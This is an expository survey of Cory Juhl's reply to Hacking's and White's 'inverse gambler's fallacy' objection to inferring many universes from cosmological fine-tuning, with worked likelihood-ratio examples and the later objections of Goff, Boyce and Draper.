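# Cory Juhl on fine-tuning, many universes and the inverse gambler's fallacy

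## Hacking's gambler and White's case against inferring many universes

Cory Juhl's *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) is about whether the fact that our universe permits life is evidence that many other universes exist. Juhl agrees with the philosopher Ian Hacking that some inferences from one striking outcome to many unseen trials are fallacious. But he thinks Hacking, and later Roger White, were wrong to treat arguments for many universes as examples of this fallacy.

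The dispute starts from fine-tuning, the claim in physics that life requires physical constants and initial conditions to fall in a very small part of their possible range. The term does not imply that anyone set these values. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, gives the strength of gravity and the mass of the electron as examples. Another is the speed at which the early universe expanded. Bostrom (2002) explains in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* that if the universe had expanded very slightly faster, matter would have thinned out into a sparse hydrogen gas and no galaxies would have formed. If it had expanded very slightly slower, it would have collapsed again soon after the big bang. Fine-tuning is an empirical claim and could turn out false. Our best theories have about twenty free parameters, and a better theory might have fewer, or only ones that make little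 difference to life. Bostrom still thinks the case for fine-tuning is strong, and the philosophers in this exchange mostly assume it and argue about what would follow.

The many-universes hypothesis (M) might follow from fine-tuning. It says that a large number of universes exist, with constants that vary at random between them. A "universe" here is a large region of space and time with little or no causal contact with the others. The inference is appealing because if there is only one universe, it would be an enormous fluke for it to have the right constants for life. If there are a great many, it is no surprise that one of them does, and we live in one of the few where anybody can. Many philosophers and physicists accept some version of this reasoning, as Saad (2025) notes in *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse*.

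Both sides agree that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, and that the test for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the hypothesis's prior odds by this ratio gives its odds after the evidence. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, but it turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into only 4 to 1,000, so a hypothesis can be confirmed and remain very improbable. Hacking and White find that the fact that our universe permits life has a ratio of exactly 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Their conclusion allows that M may be true and that other evidence may support it.

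"Beforehand" needs some care, since everyone who has wondered about M already knew that life exists. If we include that knowledge in the background, the existence of a life-permitting universe has probability 1 on either hypothesis, so it cannot favor one over the other. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, therefore keeps the background knowledge sparse enough that it does not entail life. The probabilities below likewise measure how much one should have expected a life-permitting universe, setting aside that we are in one.

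### The gambler who saw a double six

The ordinary gambler's fallacy is about the future. In an example Landsman uses in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015), someone watches 35 throws of two fair dice without a double six and wrongly concludes that the next throw has a better than 1 in 36 chance of producing one.

Hacking (1987), in *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, described a mistaken inference from a present outcome to past trials. A gambler walks into a room just before a roll of the dice. A kibitzer (an onlooker) asks whether this will be the first roll of the night or there have already been many. The gambler asks to see the roll before betting on the answer, and the kibitzer agrees for a small fee. The dice show a double six, and the gambler decides, "I think there have been quite a few rolls."

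The gambler has wasted the fee, because fair dice show a double six on one roll in 36 whether the roll is the first of the night or the five-hundredth. The likelihood ratio for "many earlier rolls" is therefore 1. The mistake is tempting because a very similar claim is true. A long night of rolls is much likelier than a single roll to include a double six *at some point*. If the gambler had stayed outside and heard only that a double six had come up at some time that night, inferring many rolls need not have been a fallacy, as Bostrom grants on Hacking's behalf. But the gambler knows specifically that *this* roll was a double six, and earlier rolls do not make that likelier.

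Hacking's target was a cosmology he associated with the physicist John Wheeler. In a Wheeler cosmology, there is one universe at a time. Each begins in a big bang and ends in a crunch, which bounces into a new big bang with new random values for the constants. Hacking thought that someone who sees our well-suited constants and infers a long line of failed universes before ours reasons exactly as the gambler does.

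Hacking made an exception for a view he attributed to another physicist, Brandon Carter, on which every possible big-bang universe exists alongside ours. He thought this view did explain our existence, because the explanation involved no chance. Our existence follows from the premises that "we are a possible universe, and all possible ones exist". It doesn't follow on Wheeler's picture, because there could have been a very long sequence of universes without one like ours.

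Hardly anyone has followed Hacking in this. Van Brakel (1988), in *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?*, imagines a deity who makes universes by drawing balls from an urn, at first one at a time and later, with many hands and many identical urns, all at once. The second method is quicker, but the chances are the same. This refutes the idea that coexistence as such could matter, but it is less effective against Hacking's actual reason, which was that Carter's collection is *complete*. Bostrom has a better reply to that. If Wheeler's sequence runs long enough, the probability that it includes a universe like ours gets as close to 1 as you like, and it is hard to see why an explanation that is perfect when the probability is 1 should be worthless when it is slightly lower.

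If the two cases must be judged alike, one can either defend Wheeler's or reject Carter's, and White rejects Carter's. His version of the objection applies, for arithmetical reasons, both to universes in sequence and to universes that exist all at once.

### White's calculation

White published his argument in 2000, two years after Phil Dowe had made a similar one. White supposes that a big bang can turn out in n equally probable ways, T1 to Tn, each a full set of constants and initial conditions, and that only T1 permits life. Each universe gets its configuration at random, independently of the rest, like a roll of an n-sided die. He uses α (alpha) as a name for the particular universe that is in fact ours, whatever properties it might have had. It is not trivial that α permits life, because α, as White puts it, "had a slim chance of containing life at all". It would be trivial if α just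 meant "the universe we live in".

There are now two ways to state what we have observed:

- E: α has T1.
- E′: some universe has T1.

The probability that any one universe misses T1 is 1 − 1/n, so the probability that all k independent universes miss it is (1 − 1/n)^k. The probability of E′, that at least one of them hits T1, is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k, which grows with k. The probability of E is 1/n regardless of k, because α gets one roll and the other universes have no influence on it.

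With n = 36 the universes behave like Hacking's pairs of dice, with T1 as the double six:

| Universes (k) | Probability of E′ | Probability of E | Likelihood ratio of E′, against one universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.028 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 0.506 | 0.028 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 0.940 | 0.028 | 33.8 |

Someone who began at even odds between one universe and five, and who then learned E′ and nothing else, should move to about 83% in favour of five. Someone who learned E should stay at 50%. (For a realistic n, which would be vastly larger than 36, the ratio for E′ comes out at roughly k so long as k is much smaller than n. A million universes would then get about a million times the support that a single one gets. So a great deal depends on which of the two statements we use.)

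This is the this-universe objection: many universes make it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that ours does. White applies it even to Carter's hypothesis, on which every configuration is guaranteed to occur somewhere. That guarantees E′ but leaves open which universe has T1.

A defender of M could reply that we know something that confirms M, because E′ confirms M and follows from E, which we know.

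White answers with an example. Suppose I feel sick today, and somebody suggests that perhaps Adam got drunk last night. I object that Adam's drinking would not make *me* any likelier to feel sick. They agree, but reply that it makes it likelier that *someone in the room* feels sick, and we know that someone does, because I do. This is clearly no reason to think that Adam was drinking. The reply violates the total evidence requirement, that a hypothesis must be judged on everything known. In White's words, we cannot in general "set aside a specific piece of evidence in favor of a weaker piece".

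Hacking had already made the same point with a drowning. John, an excellent swimmer, drowned in Lake Ontario. It follows that he drowned in Lake Ontario or the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane was raging in the Gulf at the time. It would explain well why a strong swimmer drowned in one place or the other, but it had nothing to do with John's death.

Some philosophers have offered counterexamples to the requirement. Goff thinks that none of them is genuine, and even opponents of White's conclusion tend not to dispute the requirement. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) quote the passage about Adam and call all of it correct, but still argue that our evidence confirms M. They are right that one can accept the requirement and reject White's conclusion, because the requirement obliges us to use E but does not settle what the probability of E is.

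### Where the 1/n comes from

White supports the figure of 1/n by saying that the events that produce universes do not causally affect one another's outcomes. Bostrom objects that nobody knows this, and that some cosmologists have proposed models on which it is false. In Lee Smolin's speculative model, universes produce new ones through black holes and pass on some of their properties. In models based on inflation (a very rapid early expansion of space), universes arise from a common background and so share causes. Bostrom is right about the physics, but it is not clear how much this damages White's argument. The formula for E′ needs independence, but the figure for E needs only that α's own chance of getting T1 is the same whether or not other universes exist. That can be so even when the universes' outcomes are correlated. A common background need not violate this condition, though Smolin's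 kind of inheritance might.

Isaacs and colleagues see a different gap, between the *chance* that a universe has life and how confident one should be in a sentence that uses a name for it. Suppose there are two universes, One and Two, labelled where no inhabitant can read the labels. Let β name Universe One if One contains life, and Universe Two otherwise. If One does contain life, then β is Universe One, which had a chance of only 1/n. Yet before we know how things turned out, we should give "β contains life" the probability that at least one of the two has life, which for n = 36 is 0.055 and not 0.028. The name β is contrived, but we introduced the name α from inside a universe that we already knew to contain life, so it is at least unclear that 1/n is the right prior for "α contains life". White came to regret having put the argument in terms of the name. In a 2003 postscript he restated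 it in terms of what *I* observe, and said that the crucial issue did not depend on these puzzles. Whether this first-person version fares better depends on how one treats the fact that nobody can observe a lifeless universe. Several critics had pressed that point against Hacking in 1988, and White answers it with dice cases of his own.

Even with the name left alone, the calculation has a strange consequence, which Bostrom was the first to press. Suppose you learn the evidence in two stages, first that some universe has T1 and then that it is α. In the example with one universe or five, the first stage favours five by a factor of 4.7. The second stage exactly cancels this, leaving the total evidence neutral. Given that some universe has T1, α is certain to have it if there is only one universe, but the probability is only 0.21 if there are five. So learning that the universe with T1 is α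 counts heavily in favour of there being just one. Bostrom finds this hard to believe, and asks what is so special about α that this should matter.

Schell finds the answer in how White set up the problem. White's model makes α special because α exists whether there is one universe or many, while every other universe exists only if there are many. White never argues for this assumption, but his figure of 1/n for the probability of E depends on it. α must exist to have T1, so the probability of E is the probability that α exists times the probability that α has T1 if it exists. The second factor is 1/n on both hypotheses, so the product is 1/n on both only if the first factor is 1 on both.

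White's argument needs only the weaker assumption that α is equally likely to exist on either hypothesis, even if it is certain on neither. Schell, who credits the point to Darren Bradley and to Juhl, shows that the ratio for E then stays at 1. In Hacking's story the corresponding assumption holds automatically, because the gambler walks in on a roll that is about to happen however many came before it. Nothing comparable in the cosmological case guarantees the assumption for α, and Juhl disagrees with White about whether it holds. He thinks that α is more likely to exist if there are many universes than if there is one.

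## Juhl's argument that our universe is likelier to exist if there are many

Juhl does not dispute Hacking's view of the gambler. According to Goff and Schell, he argues that White's own evidence E, that α permits life, is more probable if there are many universes. He defends the arguments for many universes without relying on E′, the weaker statement that some universe permits life.

Juhl objects to White's assumption that α is as likely to exist if there is one universe as if there are many. He complains that this privileges α over all the other universes that might have existed. He can still agree that other universes have no effect on α's constants.

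### What the privilege amounts to

Suppose there are ten possible universes, of which either exactly one or exactly five exist. (The numbers here and below are illustrations, not Juhl's own.) The ten universes' probabilities of existing add up to the number that exist, which is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. So some of the possible universes must be likelier to exist if five exist than if only one does.

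If we treat all ten possible universes alike, each one's probability of existing rises from 1/10 if there is one universe to 5/10 if there are five. White's model instead gives α a probability of 1 in both cases, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 0 if there is one universe and 4/9 if there are five. White's argument needs only that α's probability be the same in both cases, so White could instead set it at 1/10. But then the average probability of the other nine would have to rise from 1/10 to 49/90. That seems no less arbitrary, though it now disfavors α instead of favoring it.

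Darren Bradley, who published a similar reply in the same year as Juhl, called the assumption that α is certain to exist "chauvinism of the highest order". Juhl's own requirement, in Schell's report, is that a model should treat no universe as physically special. The simplest way to meet it is to give every possible universe the same chance of existing. If k universes exist out of N possible ones, α then exists with probability k/N. With a single universe the probability is 1/N, so the ratio between the two is k, whatever N is. If there were a million possible universes, α's existence would be very improbable on either hypothesis, but it would still be five times likelier with five universes than with one. (N does have to be finite, or there are no such fractions to compare.)

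Schell points out that the reply doesn't need to assign possible universes chances of existing, which may seem extravagant. It requires only that we know nothing about our universe, apart from its constants, that we should have expected more strongly if it were the only one. In an example of Bradley's, we do know something like that, because we discover that ours is the first in a temporal sequence of universes whose length we don't know. White's conclusion would be correct in that case, since a first universe exists whether or not others follow, but we have no such information.

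### The gambler's roll and an atom called Fred

The roll was going to happen in any case, so Hacking's gambler is like someone who knows that their universe came first. Juhl can therefore call the gambler's inference a fallacy and still defend the cosmological one.

An example from Manson and Thrush's *Fine‐Tuning, Multiple Universes, and the “This Universe” Objection* (2003) makes the difference easier to see, although they designed it for another purpose. We want to know how many uranium atoms there are in a one-kilogram sample, but our Geiger counter is broken. An oracle who knows every uranium atom by name spends an hour with the sample and reports that exactly one atom decayed, and that it was Fred. Surely we can now estimate the number of atoms from uranium's half-life. But other atoms do not make *Fred* more likely to decay, so Manson and Thrush thought that White's total evidence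 requirement would forbid the estimate and must therefore be wrong.

Draper, Draper and Pust (2007), in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, defend the requirement by noting that we learn from the oracle's report that only Fred decayed, and also that Fred is *in the sample*. Fred is no likelier to be there than any other uranium atom, so Fred's presence is much more probable if the sample contains many of them. Once we count this, the specific report supports "many atoms" exactly as strongly as merely learning that one atom decayed.

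They then change the story so that we know from the start that Fred is in the sample, and the oracle tells us only that he decayed. In this version, the report is no evidence for other atoms.

Juhl's reply works only if α's existence is new evidence, as Fred's presence is in the original story. White treats it as something we already know, like Fred's presence in the changed story. Draper and his co-authors side with White about the universe, so they would not welcome this use of their analysis. But their analysis shows that Juhl's reasoning is sound in at least one ordinary case, and that one can respect the total evidence requirement without accepting White's answer.

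Oppy (2006), in *Arguing about Gods*, accepts that White is right in some circumstances. Suppose that a universe, α, comes into existence first, and a random process fixes its constants a little later. Just before that "cosmic roll of the dice", α's chance of getting T1 is 1/n, however many other universes there are. Oppy says that Hacking's objection is "clearly right" about this case, but he denies that this settles the matter. The figure of 1/n is conditional on the whole history of the world up to the roll, including the fact that α exists, and Oppy asks what is so special about that information. He prefers to start from necessary truths that we could know without any observation, which leave open whether α exists.

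### If a haecceity makes our universe the one it is

α can be likelier to exist on one hypothesis than on another only if there is something that its existence consists in. White assumes that α could have had other constants, and so could have been lifeless. Goff calls this the contingency assumption. The assumption is metaphysical, but it is connected to the probabilities in the argument, which concern what it is reasonable to expect. Goff illustrates the connection with his own parentage. If he takes as background both the facts about his ancestry and the thesis that nobody could have had different parents, he must assign zero probability to being a child of Elizabeth II. Similarly, a view about which features a universe must have limits the possibilities to which we can assign probability.

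Juhl argues, on Goff's reading, that White's objection fails whether the contingency assumption is true or false.

In the first case, α could have had any of the n configurations, so its configuration is not what makes it α. Juhl supposes that what makes it α is a haecceity, the property of being this particular thing, independent of all its qualities. Two universes could then share every quality and still be two, because each would have its own haecceity.

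Oppy works this out in more detail. Any haecceity can go with any configuration, so m haecceities and n configurations make m × n combinations. At most m universes can exist together, because no two can share a haecceity. With ten haecceities and 36 configurations, there are 360 combinations, and only one of them is α with T1.

- If one universe exists, α is that universe with probability 1/10 and then has T1 with probability 1/36. The probability that α exists and permits life is 1/360.
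- If five exist, α is among them with probability 5/10, and the chance of T1 is still 1/36. The probability is 5/360.

The likelihood ratio is 5, whereas White's is 1. If all ten universes exist, the probability rises to 1/36, which is White's figure of 1/n. So in this model White's figure is correct only when every possible universe exists.

Equal chances also remove the odd result that Bostrom found in White's calculation, where learning that the universe with T1 was α strongly favoured a single universe. In the model with ten haecceities, given that some universe has T1, the probability that α has it is 0.100 if there is one universe and 0.106 if there are five. The second number is slightly higher because, with five universes, more than one may have T1. Learning that it is α therefore favours five universes, but only very slightly. This seems to me what we should expect, since the name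 could as easily have belonged to any of the others.

### If the constants do

Suppose that the contingency assumption is false, and that a universe could not have had constants other than its own. Boyce, in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, lists several reasons someone might believe this. Perhaps a universe's laws are part of what makes it the universe it is. Perhaps only one set of laws is possible. Or perhaps the laws describe how a universe's most basic properties behave, and no universe could have had different basic properties.

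If T1 defines α, and only one universe can have T1, then "α has T1" and "some universe has T1" are true in the same circumstances. White's argument depends on distinguishing these two statements. Everyone agrees that many universes make it likelier that T1 occurs somewhere, so on this view many universes also make it likelier that α exists.

There are now 36 possible universes, one for each configuration. Oppy rules out repeats using the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two things can be exactly alike. The probability that α exists is then 1/36 if there is one universe and 5/36 if there are five. If α exists, it is certain to permit life.

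| What makes a universe α | Statement | One universe | Five universes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its haecceity (10 possible universes) | α exists | 1/10 | 5/10 | 5 |
| | α permits life, if it exists | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1 |
| | α exists and permits life | 1/360 | 5/360 | 5 |
| Its constants (36 possible universes) | α exists | 1/36 | 5/36 | 5 |
| | α permits life, if it exists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
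| | α exists and permits life | 1/36 | 5/36 | 5 |

Rodney Holder had argued along these lines in 2002. In his model, as Draper and colleagues describe it, there are 100 possible universes, ten of which permit life, and ours is one of those ten. He compares the hypothesis that only one universe exists with the hypothesis that all 100 do. If all 100 exist, ours is certain to be among them. If only one exists, the probability that it is ours is 1/100, so the existence of our universe favours the hypothesis that all 100 exist by a factor of 100. The weaker evidence that some life-permitting universe exists favours it by a factor of only 10, because a single universe would have a 10/100 chance of permitting life. Holder accepts the total evidence requirement, and in his model following it strengthens the case for many universes.

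Holder is less convincing on why we should believe that our universe has its constants essentially. He accuses White of a modal fallacy, a confusion about what is possible or necessary. White uses "α" as a rigid name, one that picks out the same universe in every possible situation, and Holder thinks that White therefore has no right to say that α might have been lifeless. Goff has two good answers. We may pick out our universe by, in effect, pointing at what is around us, which leaves open which of its features it could have lacked. Or we may pick it out by a description that it need not have satisfied. We identify water as the colourless, odourless stuff that falls from the sky, but there could have been water that didn't fit this description at all. So White can use T1 to identify α without conceding that α had to have T1.

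Manson and Thrush claimed less than Holder. They described a view on which each possible set of constants is a "cosmic essence" that defines one universe, and noted that White's objection fails if that view is correct. They did not say that it is correct, only that Hacking and White had assumed the opposite without arguing for it. Boyce reads Juhl as likewise objecting that the assumption is undefended, and credits only Oppy with the argument that White's objection fails on either view. Goff credits Juhl with that argument and says that Oppy filled in the details a year later. Schell's page references fit Goff's reading better, since he cites Juhl for the claim about essential constants and, two pages later, for the claim that no universe is privileged.

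A defender of White can answer Manson and Thrush by supplying the missing argument that our universe could have had other constants. That would not help against Juhl or Oppy, who also get a ratio of 5 on that assumption. Nor would it help to propose that some other property makes our universe the one it is, because, as Goff notes, more universes would presumably make that property more likely to turn up too.

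### The place of fine-tuning in the argument

The number 36, which stood for how special the life-permitting constants are, has no effect on either ratio. If all 36 configurations permit life in the haecceity model, the probability that α exists and permits life becomes 1/10 with one universe and 5/10 with five, so the ratio is still 5. Where constants define a universe, the universe with a barren configuration, such as T6, is also five times likelier to exist if there are five universes than if there is one. Likewise, in Holder's model, our universe's existence would favour the full collection by a factor of 100 even if all 100 possible universes permitted life.

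The two versions still differ somewhat in their evidence. If constants define our universe, the evidence is at least about its constants, which happen to be the ones that life needs. If a haecceity defines it, the evidence is just that α exists and doesn't involve the constants at all. Critics complain that an argument like this proves too much.

Juhl saw this consequence and accepted it, which Schell notes is unusual among philosophers on either side. Juhl wrote that being fine-tuned for life is only one of many equally improbable ways the laws and initial conditions could have turned out, and that "it is not fine-tuning per se that does the work in the inference".

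## Objections to Juhl and his later papers

### An argument that any universe would support

White objected to arguments like Juhl's before Juhl published one, in a postscript he added when his paper was reprinted in Manson's *God and Design* (2003). He pointed out that many universes make it more likely that some universe has T1, but also that some universe has T2 or any other configuration. He wrote that it can't be true that our universe would have been evidence for other universes no matter how it had turned out. He contrasted M with the hypothesis that somebody designed our universe. Design makes a life-permitting universe more likely and a universe of scattered hydrogen atoms less likely, so the evidence could have counted against it.

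Schell calls this the promiscuity objection. He adds that the mere contingency of our universe is trivial evidence, while the existence of other universes is far from trivial. Goff is also suspicious of an argument that makes support for M so easy to get. Draper and colleagues say that Holder, whose reasoning has the same feature, has really given a cosmological argument, the traditional name for an argument that starts from the mere existence of things that might not have existed and usually concludes that God exists.

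Juhl accepts that fine-tuning does no work in his inference, so the objection refutes him only if White is right that such a pattern of confirmation is impossible. White's claim resembles a genuine rule of probability. If you are about to learn which of several mutually exclusive outcomes has occurred, they cannot all raise the probability of the same hypothesis. But "α exists" does not exclude the existence of other possible universes. If there are five universes, five statements of this kind are true together, and each can favour five universes over one without breaking the rule. There is also a possible fact that would count against M. With ten possible universes, α fails to exist with probability 9/10 if there is one universe and 5/10 if there are five, so the news that α did not exist would favour a single universe. (Nobody in α could ever receive this news, which may be why the argument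 seems too easy.)

The objection therefore seems to reveal a serious drawback of the position without refuting it. If a haecceity makes α the universe it is, someone who knew only that our universe exists, and that it might not have, would have the same evidence for M as a modern physicist. Anyone drawn to M by fine-tuning would have to give up their original reason for believing it.

Other ways of treating the evidence have a similar consequence. Isaacs and colleagues imagine someone who knows only general facts, and nothing about which universe they are in. This person considers two hypotheses, a single universe and a collection of 10^100 universes, and the collection has a prior probability of one in a million. They then learn that somebody reads a particular 410-page book of random-looking letters. There are so many possible books of this kind that a reader of that one is very improbable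 on either hypothesis, but nearly 10^100 times more likely if there are many universes. The probability of many universes rises to 99.999…%, with 94 nines. Isaacs and colleagues call such results "alien", and then ask what changes when we add evidence about our own place in the world. But their example doesn't involve haecceities, so rejecting haecceities would not be enough to avoid promiscuity.

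### Boyce's narrower question

Boyce defends White by asking only whether *fine-tuning* supports M. Like Draper and colleagues, he therefore treats the existence of α as background knowledge. White then needs to assume only that, given that α exists, other universes don't make α more likely to permit life. That assumption holds whether α's constants are contingent or essential. Juhl's factor of 5 came entirely from the probability that α exists, which Boyce doesn't consider because he takes α's existence as given.

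Boyce concludes that fine-tuning gives us no evidence for M beyond what we already have from the existence of α. Juhl can accept this, and had said much the same himself. They could still disagree about whether α's existence is evidence, but Boyce does not try to show that it isn't. He even grants that it would be conclusive if α were essentially the 137th universe in a sequence, since its existence would then entail that there had been at least 137. He replies only that this evidence would not come from fine-tuning.

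Treating α's existence as background knowledge also does not remove its effect. If α is five times likelier to exist with five universes than with one, anyone who takes its existence for granted should already have raised their odds on five universes over one fivefold. Boyce admits that his probabilities, which take all metaphysically necessary truths for granted, may not be the ones that should guide our confidence in M. And if our universe has its constants essentially, his reasoning implies that its fine-tuning is not evidence for any hypothesis, including design.

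### Infinitely many haecceities

Goff's objection would undermine the factor of 5 itself. Juhl's argument, at least as Oppy works it out, assumes that the number of possible haecceities is finite, and Goff asks what could limit it. If there are infinitely many, he says, the probability that α exists is 1/∞ whether there is one universe or a trillion, so its existence supports neither hypothesis.

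If all possible universes have equal chances, the ratio between five universes and one stays at 5 as the number of possible universes grows, but only while that number is finite:

| Possible universes | Probability of α if one exists | Probability of α if five exist | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 5 |
| Infinitely many | 0 | 0 | undefined |

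In the infinite case the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, not 1. So Goff needs a reason to treat the two zeros as equal support, and Juhl needs a reason to think the infinite case resembles the very large finite ones.

We can sometimes compare two hypotheses even when both give the evidence zero probability. A dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board, whether you throw one dart or five. But five darts are about five times as likely as one to leave a hole very close to the point, and this stays true however close we require the hole to be. A hole at a point chosen in advance therefore favours five darts over one. Juhl can't use this method, because it depends on some points being nearer than others, and no haecceity is nearer to α's than any other.

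Goff makes the related point that if a constant could take infinitely many values, the life-permitting range might also seem to have a probability of 1/∞, however wide it was. Robin Collins answers that we should consider only the values for which we can tell whether life would be possible. That range is finite because, for example, our physical theories apply only below certain energies. John Leslie had compared this to a bullet that hits one of a few flies on a large bare patch of wall. The shot is remarkable even if flies cover the rest of the wall, because a slightly different aim would have missed.

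We cannot narrow down haecceities in a comparable way. We cannot restrict attention to some group because it includes α's haecceity, since α's existence is the evidence we are trying to assess. We also cannot pick out a natural group by its qualities, because haecceities have none. Goff seems right about this. Draper and colleagues had already raised the problem of infinity against Holder, and they applied it to universes defined by their constants too.

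M could include the claim that *every* possible haecceity is instantiated, which would make α certain to exist. Goff replies that if we may build α's existence into a hypothesis, it is more economical to suppose that only α exists. But there are as many hypotheses of that kind as there are possible universes, so "only α exists" would start with a tiny share of our confidence that there is a single universe.

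Juhl's best reply may be to stop counting haecceities and adopt the version of his argument that Schell describes, which relies on our having no special information about our universe. That version starts from the fact that some universe has T1, which favours five universes over one by a factor of 4.7 when there are 36 configurations. On this version, finding out which universe has T1 doesn't change that factor, and the number of possible haecceities doesn't enter the calculation. However, Schell notes that this version is still promiscuous, because T1 would favour many universes just as strongly if all 36 configurations permitted life.

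### Bubble universes

Even if Goff is right about haecceities, Juhl still has the other half of his argument, the claim that a universe's constants make it the universe it is. Goff thinks physics rules this out, at least for the kind of multiverse most physicists have in mind when they try to explain fine-tuning.

According to the theory of eternal inflation, space as a whole never stops expanding rapidly, but particular regions do, and each becomes a "bubble universe". In string theory, the physical constants depend on the shape of extra dimensions of space that are curled up too small to see, and there are around 10^500 possible shapes. If random processes during inflation give these dimensions different shapes in different regions, different bubbles will have different constants.

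Goff argues that the region of space a bubble universe came from determines its identity. He compares this to Saul Kripke's view that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. The region that became our universe existed before its constants were settled, and the random processes that settled them might have gone differently. So our universe could have had other constants.

He considers two ways to resist. If constants alone defined a universe, two bubbles with the same constants would have to be one and the same bubble, although they were in different places. If the region and the constants defined it together, this problem would go away, but then our universe could not be identical to the region that it grew from. We would have to say that the region either went out of existence or came to constitute a second thing. Goff sees no motive for this except a wish to escape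 White's objection. (Neil Manson's 2020 survey of cosmologists, which Goff cites, gives him mild support. Those who took a side mostly thought that our universe could have had different constants, though many found the question obscure.)

This is a good case against combining essential constants with this particular multiverse, which is all that Goff claims. It also resembles the "cosmic roll of the dice", where Oppy had conceded that Hacking was right. But it does not show that α is equally likely to exist however many universes there are. If a region of space makes α the universe it is, then the more regions stop inflating, the more likely it should be that α's region is one of them. Goff would answer that any support this gives the multiverse has nothing to do with our constants.

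Juhl's appeal to bubble universes has a further limit. Eternal inflation could be true even if every bubble had the *same* constants, but physicists who want to explain fine-tuning need the constants to vary between bubbles. Suppose there are equally many bubbles on both versions. If a region or a haecceity makes α what it is, α is then equally likely to exist on either version, so its existence is not evidence for one over the other. At most, Juhl would have an argument that there are many universes, but not that their constants differ, as M requires.

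### White without the name α

In his postscript in Manson's anthology, White replaces the disputed name with "I". His new principle is that an observation I make is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more likely that *I* would make that observation. If I roll a double six in my office, that is no evidence that my colleagues are rolling dice in theirs, even though their rolls would make it more likely that somebody sees a double six. It would be evidence if some mechanism took me to whichever office produced a double six. White thinks that an argument for M needs such a story, and he suggests one in which I was once an unconscious soul, waiting for any universe that could house me.

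Juhl's complaint applies to this version with little change. In the dice example, I am in my office whether or not anyone else is rolling. White needs my existence to be equally likely with one universe or many, and using the word "I" does not guarantee this any more than using "α" did. The requirement fails even if I could have existed only in α. Draper and colleagues point out that I am still likelier to exist if there are more universes, because α is likelier to be among them. On that assumption, in the model with ten haecceities, I am five times likelier to observe that α has T1 if there are five universes than if there is one.

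White anticipates the objection that more universes contain more living creatures, and so give me more opportunities to exist. He finds the metaphysics dubious, but his main answer is that the argument would work just as well without fine-tuning. He adds that fine-tuning would weaken it, since each extra universe would then add fewer creatures on average. He "would be surprised if anyone wants to endorse an argument with these consequences". Two years later Juhl endorsed an argument that has the first consequence, that fine-tuning isn't needed. The second consequence doesn't follow, because if life is rare, the average number of creatures falls in the same proportion for one universe as for five, and five universes still contain five times as many on average as one.

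In his last reply, White again makes the assumption that Juhl rejects, that if there is only one universe, it is *ours*. An objector suggests that, given that somebody exists, I am as likely to exist if there are many universes as if there is one. White answers that if ours is the only universe and there is life, the life must be in ours, whereas if there are other universes, it might be in one of those instead.

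Draper and his co-authors have a better reason for favouring the first person. Nobody can rationally doubt their own existence, so perhaps we should treat "I exist" as certain on every hypothesis. They apply this to Holder's model of 100 possible universes. If all 100 exist, α certainly exists, but the probability that it is mine is 1/100. If just one exists, the probability that it is α is 1/100, and if it is α, it is certainly mine. The probability of "α is my universe" is therefore 1/100 either way, so the support that Holder found disappears.

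Draper and colleagues use a story to test whether one's own existence is ever evidence. God picks a number from 0 to 100 at random and puts a black ball in a box if it is 0 or 1, and a white ball otherwise, so the probability of white is 99/101. God then tells me that a 0 would also have prevented me from existing, and the probability rises to 99/100. They answer that it rises because I have learned *which number* would have prevented my existence, and not, as it may seem, because I exist, which I knew all along.

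They think anyone who relies on their own existence as evidence has a serious problem to solve, though they do not say that it can never be evidence. The same reasoning would cause trouble for White. If I can exist only in a life-permitting universe, and my existence is certain on every hypothesis, then a life-permitting universe is also certain on every hypothesis, so its existence cannot confirm anything. White thinks the existence of such a universe confirms design, and in the postscript he defends this by asking how much design raises the probability that I exist.

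### Juhl's papers of 2006 and 2007

Leeds (2007) answered Juhl in *Juhl on many worlds*, published in the same journal as the original paper. Friederich (2019), in *Fine-Tuning as old evidence, double-counting, and the multiverse*, counts Leeds among those who agree with Hacking and White that the inference is fallacious. He also names Leeds as one of several philosophers who pointed out that the fitness of the constants for life is old evidence, which can support M only if we leave it out of the background knowledge. A common way to do that is to imagine someone who knows everything we know except the old evidence. In this case, that person would have to be unaware of their own existence. Friederich admits this is strange but thinks the alternatives are worse.

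The journal printed Juhl's *Fine-tuning and old evidence* (2007) directly after Leeds's paper. In it Juhl accuses defenders of M of counting evidence twice. His example is a prosecutor who says we should take a suspect seriously because her fingerprints are on the murder weapon, and then says we should be even more suspicious of her for the same reason.

The charge concerns M's prior probability. A high likelihood ratio is not enough to make a hypothesis believable, as Friederich shows with the example of a creator determined to make a universe exactly like ours in every detail. That hypothesis makes everything we observe certain, but it is too contrived to believe. M therefore needs independent support, and Juhl doubts that we could find any by pure reasoning. Data from physics would come from inside our own universe, so they would entail that our universe exists, and therefore that some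 universe has the right constants for life. If we use that fact to give M a respectable prior, we cannot "double dip" by using it again in the argument from fine-tuning.

Friederich thinks the warning is useful but that we can in principle avoid the mistake. Data that entail that the constants permit life usually contain other information. For example, detailed patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe support inflation, and nobody could have predicted them just from the fact that life is possible. We can base M's prior on this extra information and save the fact that the constants permit life for the argument from fine-tuning. Separating the two may be hard in practice. Juhl's own 2005 argument needs the same care, because any observation we make in α entails that α exists.

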